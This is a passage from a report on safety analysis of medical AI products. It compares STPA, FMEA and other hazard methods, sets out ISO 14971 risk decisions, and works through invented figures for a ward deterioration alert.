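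Some of the closest evidence comes from Kenya, where researchers studied a language model that advised clinicians in 16 primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and clinicians let 67 of these recommendations, more than half, into the final patient record. In 118 visits, which may include some of the same ones, the advice fully removed an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that investigators linked to the software. Good advice may have offset the harmful advice, or the harmful advice may have had effects too rare or too slow for the trial to detect.

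## Whether system-level methods find hazards that other methods miss

Before release, a manufacturer has no record of its product's failures in use, so it has to look for hazards by analysis. Supporters of STPA say it reveals hazards that analysts using FMEA or fault trees would miss. This could mean that analysts write longer lists, that they find important hazards they would otherwise have overlooked, or that fewer people are injured. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, because a team can lengthen its list by splitting one hazard into two, or identify a deadly hazard that a hospital then does nothing about.

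### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis. Each of three groups of seven analysed a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system, using a different method for each. This produced nine analyses, three with each method, and every analysis ended with a list of safety requirements for the software.

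| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement reported | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students listed about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took 23% longer, so they listed only about 10% more per minute. The difference in the number of requirements was statistically significant, but it is based on nine analyses by people with little experience of safety work.

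Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the correct answers that somebody found. Here the total is everything the groups wrote down, whether or not it mattered. The three averages add up to 100%, which can happen only if no two methods led to the same requirement or if the researchers counted a shared requirement once for each method. The latter seems more likely, and if so, the figures show that students wrote more with STPA but not that they found anything the other methods had missed. The second row is more useful because it counts kinds of problem, such as a missing input or a wrong output. STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA on that measure.

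### Two analyses of one collision-avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) matched the hazards found by FMEA and STPA one by one in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They studied a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. One of them had already analysed it with STPA. Another, who had 20 years of industrial experience, then did an FMEA without reading the STPA results. The two analyses took roughly the same time.

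The STPA identified 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each covered two FMEA entries. Another 11 hazards appeared only in the STPA, and 8 only in the FMEA. Three of the STPA-only hazards involved the car braking unnecessarily. The FMEA-only hazards included a failed switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker posing as a measuring device.

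Neither method's extra hazards were obviously more important than the other's. The STPA analyst rated 16 of the 22 hazards as catastrophic, and the FMEA analyst rated 15 of the 21 as catastrophic or critical, though they used different scales. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals. Two of the hazards found only by STPA concerned interactions between components, while none of those found only by FMEA did. This fits the claims made for STPA, but two is a very small number. Neither analyst listed a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, although it depends on a driver responding to the warning.

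They also point out that earlier comparisons of STPA with bottom-up methods such as FMEA came from people who had helped develop STPA. In one study they review, Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans and found 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official analyses. This is useful to the people who run the procedure, but a fresh team will often find gaps in a finished analysis whatever method it uses, and no second team used FMEA to look for them.

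### Wrong-patient errors in radiotherapy

TomoTherapy is a radiotherapy system in which the radiation source circles the patient. In *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019) analysed it with STPA and compared their results with an earlier FMEA by a clinical team. They identified 99 unsafe control actions. Their paper gives the number of FMEA failure modes as 104 in one place and 74 in another, but neither figure can be fairly compared with the 99, because one failure mode may correspond to several unsafe control actions.

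Their comparison of two analyses of the same error is more informative. The FMEA team recognised that an operator might treat the wrong patient, and gave the cause as "lack of attention". Yamaguchi and Thomas described five scenarios. A patient with a similar name might answer "yes" over an intercom, or the intercom might connect to the wrong room. A patient might not hear the question or speak the operator's language. Someone might change the schedule without telling the operator, or the operator might assume the reception desk had already checked the patient's identity. The intercom might also be broken.

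These explanations lead to better safeguards. A team that blames inattention will probably tell operators to be more careful. Yamaguchi and Thomas instead proposed keeping the machine locked until staff scan a wristband that matches the treatment file, which would work even if the operator were tired. This example is good evidence that STPA can help analysts explain a hazard, but the FMEA team had also identified the hazard.

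The comparison also favoured STPA from the start. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Leveson advised on the research and reviewed the results. The FMEA team had mainly been looking for human errors in the clinic's workflow, so it had less reason to examine software and hardware. No independent reviewer judged which scenarios were credible. FMEA also doesn't limit a failure to one cause, so an FMEA team could have entered five for the same failure.

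### Hits, false alarms and the Matthews correlation

To measure the accuracy of an analyst's list of risks as well as its length, researchers compare it with a benchmark, usually a list prepared by experts. A risk on both lists is a hit, a risk only on the benchmark is a miss, and a risk only on the analyst's list is a false alarm. A possible risk on neither list is a correct rejection.

Suppose two people analyse the ward alert. There are 200 possible risks to consider, and the experts regard 50 of them as real.

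| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 60 | 120 |
| Hits | 30 | 40 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 30 | 80 |
| Correct rejections | 120 | 70 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 53% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The Matthews correlation combines the four counts, hits (*H*), misses (*M*), false alarms (*F*) and correct rejections (*C*), as (*HC* − *FM*) / √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)). A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the benchmark, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means complete disagreement. Analyst B finds more of the real risks but scores lower because B's list has so many false alarms. A hospital might still prefer B's list, since a missed hazard can kill a patient while a false alarm only wastes somebody's time. The correlation does not account for this difference.

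*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) used measures of this kind to test STPA and two other system-level methods. In EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links), analysts map the connections between tasks, people and information, and ask what would happen if each connection broke. In Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System), they look for risks in each task and for risks that emerge when tasks affect one another. The study measured validity as agreement with a benchmark and reliability as agreement between the same person's first and second analyses.

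STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, so the longer lists were not measurably more accurate. The weak reliability also casts doubt on comparisons like the one by Sulaman and colleagues. If one person can get noticeably different lists by using the same method twice, two people using different methods would get different lists even if the methods were equally good.

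STPA did better in a later study, *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023). Four analysts assessed a hypothetical workplace involving hazardous manual work, each using a different method: STPA, FRAM, EAST-BL or Net-HARMS. The STPA analysis had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false-alarm rate and the highest Matthews correlation. Because only one analyst used each method, the result could mean either that STPA is the best method or that the person using it was the best analyst. All four methods are system-level ones, so the study did not compare any of them with FMEA.

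Methods for explaining past accidents have similar problems. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, found no meaningful difference in reliability between three of them, including CAST, which is based on Leveson's STAMP. A companion study of the methods' validity, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, calls for more research before people use such methods with confidence.

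### Expert benchmarks and pooled analyses

If the experts who write a benchmark overlook a hazard, an analyst who finds it is marked as raising a false alarm. The test then penalises analysts for finding hazards that others miss, which is the ability it should measure. The benchmark may also reflect the method the experts know best, and so favour analysts who use that method.

In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' Net-HARMS analyses with a benchmark that two of the three researchers had written and other experts had reviewed. Experts later examined the false alarms, which were risks that participants identified but the benchmark did not include, and judged that some might be credible. A low score can therefore come partly from a poor benchmark, although this does not explain why a person's repeated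 analyses disagree.

Individual participants in this study performed poorly against the benchmark. When Dallat and colleagues pooled the participants' lists, validity improved significantly, to a high level. This makes sense if different people overlook different hazards. If each analyst finds 40% of the hazards and their misses are independent, three analysts together will find 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The gain is smaller when analysts tend to miss the same hazards. For example, three engineers who have never worked a night shift may all overlook that the assignment list changes when the shift ends, whereas a nurse would probably mention it.

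Pooling results also makes it harder to tell whether a method is responsible for the extra findings. Sulaman and colleagues had 30 hazards after combining their two analyses, compared with 21 or 22 from each alone, but nobody knows how many two FMEAs by different people would have found. A manufacturer with time for one more analysis should have another person do it, though the evidence that this person should also use another method is much weaker.

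### Time and effort in a clinic

Systems engineers, clinicians and researchers used STPA to make opioid prescribing safer at an urban primary-care clinic. Starting from two losses, they identified 10 hazards and 49 unsafe control actions, and proposed 16 improvements involving staff and technology. Lists this long take time to write and read, but the proposals were specific enough for the clinic to use.

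The clinicians generally found STPA somewhat overwhelming. It took a lot of time, produced a lot of information and required them to give up the simpler approach of tracing one cause to one effect. Staff also thought some of the improvements would be difficult to make without strong support from senior management. The team did not compare STPA with another method, so a shorter analysis might have led to many of the same 16 proposals.

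A valuable method can still fail in practice if the people whose knowledge it needs stop taking part. Engineers could draw the control structure and fill in the tables, then ask nurses about particular situations, such as what happens to an alert when a patient moves in the evening. The nurses would not have to learn the method, but the engineers would need to recognise which situations to ask about.

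### SHARD and STPA on an assistive robot

Some teams combine methods instead of choosing between them. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues are developing MammoBot, a two-armed robot that holds patients with reduced upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, 2026). Staff cannot hold the patients themselves because of the radiation.

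The team first drew the procedure as a sequence of steps with help from radiographers, engineers and people with experience of limited mobility. It then applied SHARD, the guideword method from the Paige case, to each step. It used STPA only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient, such as the radiographer approving a position before the patient is still, or the patient moving before the robot has released its hold. The team recorded which analysis led to each change in the robot's requirements.

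| Change | From SHARD only | From STPA only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements made stricter | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The requirements that came only from STPA mostly concern what people know and how they feel. One requires the robot to show whether the system or the radiographer decides when to start the next step. SHARD led to more technical requirements, such as moving the arms to a safe position with little force after a fault. Both analyses supported locking the X-ray until the patient is stable and agrees, the arms are still, and the radiographer has confirmed.

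The team deliberately left technical faults out of the STPA, so the totals cannot show that SHARD is the more productive method or confirm the researchers' view that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. The study does show that a team can divide the work between two methods and trace every finding to a requirement. Stefanakos and colleagues treat these requirements as a basis for later testing, not as proof that the robot is safe.

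### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can fill in an STPA table in minutes, which would save much of the time the method takes. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which ChatGPT applied STPA to automatic emergency braking and to a system for managing electricity demand. The published version reports that prompts written specifically for STPA gave more relevant results, but that ChatGPT was generally more conservative and less comprehensive. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when they carried out STPA and FRAM without human help.

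*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites two other tests. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced. In the other, four models wrote scenarios for a HAZOP, the guideword method from which SHARD derives, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Newer models have surpassed the ones in these early tests, so the percentages may be a poor guide to what models can do now.

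More recent work suggests that models are better at describing a hazard than at assessing its risk. *SAFARI* (2026) presents a benchmark based on industrial records of vehicle hazard analyses. Nine leading models wrote plausible descriptions but did not reliably classify the risks under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. They often left out relevant details of the driving situation or misjudged how easily a driver could avoid the harm. The benchmark covers only one kind of malfunction, in which a vehicle accelerates or applies torque when it should not.

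Software can make a model analyse hazards systematically. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool that creates a space for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to describe an unsafe action in each space or explain why none applies. With models from five suppliers, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But it cannot create a space for a controller that the model left out.

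The tool also shows how hard it is to count the hazards that two lists share. An early version compared labels, and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Tetteh and colleagues then compared the words in each entry, but this found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than comparing meaning. Human researchers face the same difficulty. In any comparison of methods, the number of hazards that only one method found depends on how loosely the researchers matched the entries.

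*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Ten were about STPA, and only a small part of the research concerned medical devices. The models often missed rare hazards and wrote generic or duplicate entries. The omissions matter more than the duplicates, because a reviewer can easily delete a duplicate but may never notice a missing hazard.

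Siddique argues that a model's draft can also narrow what the human analyst looks for. Analysts may spend their time checking the draft's entries, and may doubt a hazard they thought of themselves if it is missing from the draft. Suppose an analyst working alone would find 60% of the hazards and a model would find 50%, independently of each other. If the analyst works without seeing the model's draft, their combined list will contain 80% of the hazards. If the analyst reads the draft first and then finds only 15% of what it missed, the final list will contain 57.5%, less than the 60% the analyst would have found alone.

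These numbers are invented, and Siddique's argument is theoretical. It draws on studies of automation bias and doesn't measure safety analysts at work. It still supports an easy precaution, which is for analysts to write their own list before using the model to look for gaps. That keeps the benefit of pooling without making the model's output their starting point.

### Finding important hazards and preventing injuries

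The comparisons moderately support the claim that people list more when they use STPA. The students listed more with it, and it produced the most risks in the tests by Hulme and colleagues, but the two analyses of the collision-avoidance system were almost the same length. There is also fairly good evidence that STPA helps analysts explain how a hazard could arise, as with the five ways an operator might treat the wrong patient.

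Whether analysts find more of the important hazards with system-level methods is much less certain. The most persuasive examples come from people who developed STPA, and independent tests do not show a consistent advantage in accuracy. In a better test, researchers would give several teams a product's design as it stood before an accident the teams had never heard of, then count how many teams using each method described what later went wrong. They would also need to include products that had no accident, because otherwise a team that warned of everything would appear to have predicted every accident.

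None of these comparisons measured injuries, and there appears to be no direct evidence that choosing STPA over another method reduces accidents. As with safety cases, serious accidents are too rare to provide such evidence, and a hospital that carries out a thorough analysis may be safer for other reasons. Researchers could instead measure a more common event that precedes harm, such as how often deteriorating patients on the wards get no timely response.

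If 5% of those patients got no timely response under safeguards from an FMEA, and 4% under safeguards from an STPA, a trial would need about 6,700 deteriorating patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned whole hospitals to one method or the other. That would be expensive but not unrealistic, given that the Swedish mammography trial enrolled about 106,000 women. The hospitals would also have to put the safeguards into practice, because identifying hazards does not by itself change what happens to patients.

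## How system-level findings are turned into risk decisions

An STPA of the ward alert might identify a hundred loss scenarios when the manufacturer has time to deal with only ten. Somebody has to decide which ones matter most, what to do about them, and whether the product is safe enough to sell. Makers of medical devices usually decide by following the process in ISO 14971, which depends partly on estimates of how likely harm is. Leveson argues that nobody can reliably estimate this for software or for new kinds of interaction, which many STPA findings are about.

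### The ISO 14971 process

*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, head of the working group behind the standard, describes a six-step process. The manufacturer plans the work, assesses the risks, controls them, evaluates the overall remaining risk, reviews the results before sale, and keeps collecting information afterwards.

The plan must contain the criteria for acceptable risk, so that nobody can change them after seeing the risk estimates. The standard does not set a limit. Luxardo, Tase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* that each manufacturer chooses its own criteria, and that similar devices end up with different ones. The choice is harder for new AI products. In *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024), a data scientist at a device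 company says that when a product has no predecessor to compare it with, the manufacturer has to devise its own way of deciding what accuracy is acceptable.

To assess a risk, the team identifies a hazardous situation, a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. On the ward, the hazard might be missing information about a patient's condition. The hazardous situation is then that a patient is deteriorating and no clinician who could act knows it. STPA analysts call that state a hazard (H1 in the ward analysis), so a team using both methods has to be careful which column they record it in.

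The team then estimates the probability of harm, often by multiplying *P*₁, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, by *P*₂, the probability that it then leads to harm. Unlike an FMEA priority number, the result is a probability that the team can compare with a limit. Elahi (2022), in *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*, recommends a separate *P*₂ for each level of severity. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 deteriorating patients get no timely response, so *P*₁ is 0.05.

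| Outcome | *P*₂ | Patients per 1,000 who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.04 | 2 |
| Permanent injury | 0.16 | 8 |
| Injury that needs extra treatment | 0.30 | 15 |
| Minor, temporary injury | 0.30 | 15 |
| Discomfort at most | 0.20 | 10 |

Many manufacturers consider only the worst outcome. Elahi objects that this outcome is often unlikely, so its risk can look small while a less severe but more common harm goes unranked. In this example, a team that looked only at deaths would miss the permanent injuries, which are four times as common as deaths.

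If a risk exceeds the limit, the manufacturer adds controls in a fixed order of preference. The best control removes the risk through design, for example by routing alerts by bed. Protective measures come next, such as a second alarm if nobody responds. Warnings, instructions and training come last. The team must verify that each control is in place and works, and check whether it creates a new risk. Elahi gives the example of a warning beep that adds to the many alarms in intensive care.

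The team then estimates the residual risk. If it is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefit. If the benefit is not large enough, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. The team must also consider the residual risks together. In one of Elahi's examples, three independent risks of death of 1%, 5% and 2% give an overall risk of 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 7.8%. Luxardo and colleagues found little published guidance on how to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

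### From a correct score to a patient who gets help

An alert helps a patient only if the model detects the deterioration and staff see the alert in time and handle it correctly. Suppose the model detects 90% of cases, and staff see 70% of those alerts in time and correctly handle 80% of the ones they see. Alerts then help 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 50.4%, of deteriorating patients. The table compares this result with the results of three possible changes.

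| Version | Detected | Seen in time | Handled correctly | Patients helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current product | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.504 |
| Better model | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.532 |
| Alerts that staff see sooner | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.648 |
| More sensitive model with more false alarms | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.418 |

Halving the model's misses would help 28 more patients in every 1,000, compared with 144 more if staff saw 90% of the alerts in time. Even a perfect model would help only 56% of patients if staff kept missing alerts at the present rate.

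The last row shows how a better detection rate can leave patients worse off. Engineers can often make a model detect more cases by lowering its alert threshold, but it then flags more stable patients too. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients deteriorate, and the lower threshold raises detection from 90% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. The software correctly flags 475 patients instead of 450, but false alarms rise from 950 to 1,900, or 38 more for each additional patient detected. If the extra alarms make nurses slower to check their phones, and timely viewing falls below about 66%, the new model helps fewer patients than the old one. A component test would measure only the changes in detection and false alarms, because it doesn't involve nurses.

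### When separately measured rates mislead

Multiplying the three rates gives the right answer only if each applies to the cases that got through the previous step, under the same conditions. The 70% must be a share of the correct alerts from this version of the model on these wards, and the 80% a share of the alerts that staff saw there. Before release, a manufacturer is more likely to have a detection rate from old patient records, a viewing rate from an earlier product and a handling rate from a simulation.

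The more sensitive model shows that it is risky to assume one rate stays the same when another changes. Averages can also hide differences in working conditions. Suppose half the alerts arrive on quiet shifts, when staff see 90% in time and handle 95% of those correctly, and half on busy shifts, when the figures are 50% and 65%. The simple averages are again 70% and 80%, so a team that multiplied them would still get 50.4%. The true figure is 53.1%, which is close, but a team with only the overall figure could not tell that busy shifts need attention, because the alert helps about 77% of deteriorating patients on quiet shifts and only 29% on busy ones.

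Kroll and colleagues describe a more dangerous form of this mistake, in which organisations multiply the failure probabilities of several components, each assumed to be low, and ignore the risk because the result is tiny. These probabilities often come from the components' makers, who assume proper maintenance. Crabtree and colleagues interviewed five practitioners, who named two related sources of risk: verifying software separately from hardware, and interactions between an AI component and the parts around it. With so few participants, the study can show that practitioners have these concerns but not how common they are.

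### The dispute over probabilities

Many engineers rate risks with a matrix that has probability on one side and severity on the other. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, argues that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Past failure rates come from older systems, which had less software and different technology. Even if the design stays the same, people start to use the system differently. Experts also tend to judge an event improbable when they cannot easily imagine how it could happen.

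In Leveson's main example, the official assessment of the Black Hawk helicopter rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the aircraft had duplicate hardware and rigorously developed software. Duplicate hardware protects against parts that wear out, but not against a design error that both copies share, and rigorous development does not help if the software's requirements are wrong. The assessment also gave a low likelihood to some losses of communication, although such a loss had contributed to a friendly-fire accident involving Black Hawks in 1994. An STPA found realistic ways in which both kinds of failure could occur.

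The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands illustrates the same problem. Leveson (2026) recounts in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that designers and operators thought a runaway reaction was impossible because tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. An estimate based on the original tests would have put the probability of a runaway reaction near zero.

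Leveson would set priorities by severity, starting from the losses people most want to avoid, and would consider the strength of the available controls instead of likelihood. One suggested ranking has four levels, shown here with examples from the ward.

| Strength | What the control does | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Design eliminates the cause | The software routes alerts by bed |
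| 2 | Design makes the cause less common | The screen shows who else has the alert |
| 3 | Design or procedures detect the problem and limit the damage | The software calls a doctor if nobody reaches the bedside |
| 4 (weakest) | Only training and procedures are available | The hospital tells nurses not to clear alerts for patients who have moved |

Yoo and Gregorian (2021) build a similar risk matrix, in which "mitigation effectiveness" replaces probability. Their ranking of mitigations is close to ISO 14971's order of preference for risk controls, so the two approaches often lead to the same control. They differ more on which problem to deal with first.

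Defenders of probabilistic assessment reply that a manufacturer with a limited budget needs to know how many patients each problem affects. Suppose the manufacturer can afford either to route alerts by bed or to combine repeated alerts so that nurses see more of them in time. Routing by bed is the stronger control, but if 2% of alerts concern patients who have recently moved, it can help at most 18 of every 1,000 deteriorating patients. Combining alerts would help 144 if it raised the share seen in time from 70% to 90%. These estimates could be badly wrong without changing the decision, because combining alerts would still help twice as many patients if it had only a quarter of the expected effect.

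Severity alone also gives little guidance when nearly every failure could kill someone. Elahi notes that most harms carry at least a small chance of death, so a manufacturer that considered only the worst outcome would find almost every risk intolerable. Leveson acknowledges the same problem with worst-case ratings. For a NASA study of crewed space missions, Leveson's group had experts rate the severity of hazards and the cost and effectiveness of ways to reduce them, then combined the ratings as weighted averages. This avoided estimating accident probability, but the weights and ratings were still numerical judgements.

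According to Elahi, when a manufacturer cannot estimate a risk, ISO 14971 lets it list the possible consequences and concentrate on reducing the risk. If the probability of a software failure cannot be quantified, IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, suggests assuming that the failure will occur. Harm is still not certain, because other events may have to happen first. Elahi adds that a defect causes problems only under particular conditions, and engineers may be able to estimate how often those conditions occur. Risks that cannot be estimated stay out of the calculated total but still count in the final judgement.

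Leveson's case against probability estimates is convincing where an "improbable" rating leads engineers to stop looking for causes, but less so as a reason to avoid estimates altogether. A trained model makes errors often enough for engineers to count them, and a hospital can count how often patients move in the evening or measure how long alerts go unseen. A manufacturer can use these figures to choose between controls without dismissing a serious, uninvestigated scenario because its estimated probability is low.

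### Ranges and sensitivity analysis

A manufacturer that is unsure of a rate can write down a range instead of a single figure. It can then do a sensitivity analysis, varying one estimate at a time while keeping the others at their original values, to see how much the result changes.

| Rate | Plausible range | Patients helped |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by the model | 0.85 to 0.93 | 48% to 52% |
| Seen in time | 0.50 to 0.85 | 36% to 61% |
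| Handled correctly | 0.70 to 0.90 | 44% to 57% |

Uncertainty about the viewing rate matters most, so a month of observing how nurses respond to alerts would be more useful than another month of testing the model. The alert would help about 30% of patients if all three rates were at the bottom of their ranges, and about 71% if all were at the top.

The manufacturer may not need a precise answer. Suppose it decided in advance that the product is worth releasing only if alerts help at least 45% of deteriorating patients. If the other rates stay the same, staff must see at least 62.5% of the alerts in time. A trial estimate of 68% to 80% would be enough to decide, but an estimate of 55% to 75% would not, because the range includes values below 62.5%.

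Changing one rate at a time can miss a link between them. For example, it would not show that the more sensitive model slows nurses down unless somebody thought to change both rates together. Estimates also go out of date. The original detection rate can become wrong through model drift, in which a model's performance changes after release, or because the model continues to learn in use. BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, the British edition of the new guidance on machine learning, covers both.

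### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several safeguards. Suppose the software sends each alert to a nurse's phone and to the ward screen, and each route fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both routes fail once in 10,000 alerts. But if a tenth of each route's failures come from the hospital network they share, both fail about once in 925 alerts, nearly 11 times as often. Making the phones more reliable would do little to reduce this, because most of the joint failures come from the hospital network. A backup that uses the mobile phone network would help much more.

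The shared cause may also be a management decision, such as leaving the night shift one nurse short. Leveson describes a similar pattern at the Bhopal chemical plant in India. The plant had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, design flaws and economic pressure undermined them, and some protective equipment was switched off to save money.

A backup also gives no protection if it has already failed unnoticed, so Elahi considers the time between tests. If a backup breaks down once every two years on average, and staff repair it only when a test reveals the fault, it is out of action about a fifth of the time with yearly tests but only about 0.5% of the time with weekly tests. A component specification that gave only the breakdown rate would not show this difference, because the equipment is the same in both cases.

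### What a test without failures can establish

The rule of three, which gives the 3/*n* limit for a model with no errors on *n* test cases, also applies to the whole product. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* independent uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*. After 3,000 uses without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single failure in those 3,000 uses would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

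The 3,000 uses have to be independent. If the test covered 100 shifts with 30 alerts each, and a network fault would stop every alert on a shift, the test included only 100 independent trials of the network, so the limit for that kind of fault is 3% of shifts.

The uses must also include enough of the situations that matter. If one alert in 50 concerns a patient who has recently moved, only about 60 of 3,000 alerts will involve a transfer. If no failure occurs among those 60, the upper limit on the failure rate for transferred patients is about 5%, not 0.1%. The manufacturer could learn more about transfers by simulating a few hundred of them than by collecting thousands more ordinary alerts. Even without probabilities, a system-level analysis helps engineers choose which situations to test.

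### One STPA constraint in the risk file

The manufacturer records all this in a risk management file. Van Vroonhoven explains that anyone should be able to trace each hazard through the file to the risk analysis, the evaluation, the controls and the residual risk. An STPA finding can enter this chain once the team has turned it into a requirement. For example, the Black Hawk analysis identified an unsafe control action in which the flight-control computers might give a command for too long because of inaccurate position readings. This finding led to a requirement that the computers check those readings.

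One constraint from the ward's STPA was that the five-minute timer must keep running until a named clinician confirms they are at the bedside. Its entry might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | A nurse acknowledges an alert when nobody is going to the bedside |
| Loss scenario | The patient has moved, and the nurse assumes that the new ward has the alert |
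| Hazardous situation | The patient is deteriorating and no clinician who could act knows it |
| *P*₁ | 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.001 |
| *P*₂ for death or permanent injury | 0.20 |
| Risk before the control | 2 in 10,000 alerts about deteriorating patients |
| Limit in the plan for faults in routing or closing alerts | 1 in 10,000 |
| Control | Acknowledging an alert silences the phone but does not stop the timer |
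| Requirement | The software calls a doctor after five minutes unless a named clinician has confirmed being at the bedside |
| Check that the control is in place | A model checker finds no other way to stop the timer |
| Check that the control works | Staff reach the patient in time in 100 simulated transfers out of 100 |
| Risk after the control | At most about 1.2 in 100,000 |
| New risk | A nurse confirms from the corridor to stop the doctor being called |

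*P*₁ combines three estimates: 2% of these alerts concern patients who have recently moved, nurses wrongly clear 50% of those alerts, and routine observation misses 10% of the patients affected. By the rule of three, the simulations support replacing the 50% with an upper limit of 3%. This limit holds only if real transfers resemble the simulated ones, so the team should record in the file what the simulations included. The new risk needs its own entry, and the team might address it by having the clinician scan the patient's wristband.

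Elahi recommends linking each control to a product requirement because manufacturers already track requirements, test them and manage changes to them. If a designer later proposes letting the nurse in charge stop the timer from the office, the link will show that the change affects this risk.

Constraints on the hospital are harder for the manufacturer to turn into risk controls. The STPA also produced a requirement that nurses measure every patient on a fixed schedule, but the manufacturer's software cannot take the measurements. The manufacturer could put the schedule in the instructions, which is the least preferred kind of control. Or it could have the screen show which measurements are overdue, a feature that engineers can at least test.

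### Four decisions an analysis can change

An analysis can lead the manufacturer to redesign the product, as with the timer. This is usually the best choice when the manufacturer controls the cause of the problem. It can also be cheaper than improving the model, since changing what happens when a nurse taps "acknowledge" requires no new training data.

The manufacturer can also narrow the intended use. Suppose the model detects only 60% of deteriorating patients who take beta-blockers. With the same response from staff, the alert would help about 34% of them, which is below the 45% minimum. The manufacturer could exclude patients who take beta-blockers until it has a better model. The software should then show no score for them, because a low score may reassure a nurse even if the manual says to ignore it. Excluded patients lose any benefit from the alert, so the manufacturer should weigh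 that benefit against the harm from misleading scores.

When safety depends on how the hospital works, the manufacturer can place a condition on the deployer. It might require each hospital to show, in a month's trial, that staff see at least 65% of alerts in time, slightly above the 62.5% needed. If the condition appears only in a contract, nobody may notice when staffing changes and the figure falls. The software could calculate the figure every week and warn the hospital's managers when it drops too low.

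The remaining decision is to refuse release. The more sensitive model detects more cases but would help only 41.8% of patients, so the manufacturer should keep the current version. To decide whether to release the product at all, the manufacturer has to compare care on a ward with the alerts to care on a ward without them. Suppose routine observation alone gets timely help to 900 of every 1,000 deteriorating patients. If the alert helps 504 and routine observation still helps 90% of the rest in time, the total rises to about 950.

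But nurses who trust the alerts may observe patients less carefully. If routine observation then finds only 75% of the patients the alert does not help, the total falls to 876, 24 fewer than with no product. The break-even point is about 80%. A manufacturer that cannot show that observation will stay above that level has no good reason to believe the product helps patients, unless a regulator allows a limited first release to collect the evidence.

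## Who must manage system-level risk, before and after release

The manufacturer controls the product, but the hospital, as deployer, assembles the system by connecting the product to its own records, phones, staff and procedures. A manufacturer can require that staff see at least 65% of alerts in time, but only the hospital can put enough nurses on the ward to meet that requirement. Before the evening transfer, nobody knew both of the facts that the injury depended on. The manufacturer knew that tapping "acknowledge" would stop the software from calling a doctor, and the hospital knew that the assignment list changed only at the end of the shift.

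Knowledge of other risks is scattered too, and the party that learns of a problem often cannot fix it.

| Fact that affects safety | Who is likely to know first | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores some group of patients badly | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
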